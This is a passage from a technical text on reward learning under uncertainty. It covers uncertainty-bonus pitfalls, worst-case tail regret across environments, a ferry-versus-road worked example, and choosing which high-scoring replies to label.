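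so uncertainty raises the score. Suppose that one reply is certainly worth −0.4 and another is worth 0 or −1 with equal probability. The first is better on average. With $\lambda=0.1$, however, the second has an effective reward of −0.07 and appears much better. A learner that combines its posterior with the policy in this way would seek out the replies it knows least about.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing reward models that estimate their uncertainty, and examines how their design and training affect the quality of those estimates. Such comparisons can support a claim about deployment only if the estimates are good on the replies an optimiser finds.

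### Which policies and environments to include

For regret to support a claim about deployment, the calculation has to include the environments the agent may face and the policy it would use in each. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be that set of environments, and let $\pi_M$ be the policy the agent would follow in environment $M$. A suitable measure is the worst tail loss over the set:

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{E}}\ \text{CVaR}_{0.95}\big[V^*_{R,M}-V^{\pi_M}_{R,M}\big]$$

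The tail average is over rewards $R$ from the posterior. If the developer deploys a finished policy, $\pi_M$ is the same policy in every environment. If the agent retrains on the learned reward in each new environment, $\pi_M$ has to be the policy that this training produces, with the same penalty and amount of optimisation. If the agent acts while it is still learning, the calculation should include its intermediate policies.

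By this calculation, the ferry is at least as good as the road under both rewards as long as between 25% and 75% of dockings are in the north, so choosing it guarantees zero regret for any timetable in that range, without more data. Outside that range, the learner has to accept some risk or find out more. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes optimising for the worst reward that fits the data. If 90% of dockings are in the north, this means taking the road, which guarantees a reward of 1 but gives up 2.6 if $R_N$ is true. Asking the customer about the piers would usually be better.

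For a language model, the most informative comparisons probably involve the replies that optimisation favours. In the example with the odd reply, labelling five random replies has a 0.5% chance of finding an odd one, while labelling the highest-scoring reply from each of five batches of 1,000 has a 99% chance. Ellis and colleagues took a similar approach when they used examples from a second domain to choose questions.

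The more environments $\mathcal{E}$ contains, the more of the reward matters to the agent's decisions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier result that, for agents with an entropy bonus, exact transfer to every small variation around some set of transition probabilities requires identifying the reward up to a constant. A learner that needs such transfer has to narrow the reward itself, but one that faces a short list of known environments, or can tolerate a small loss, may be able to stop much earlier.
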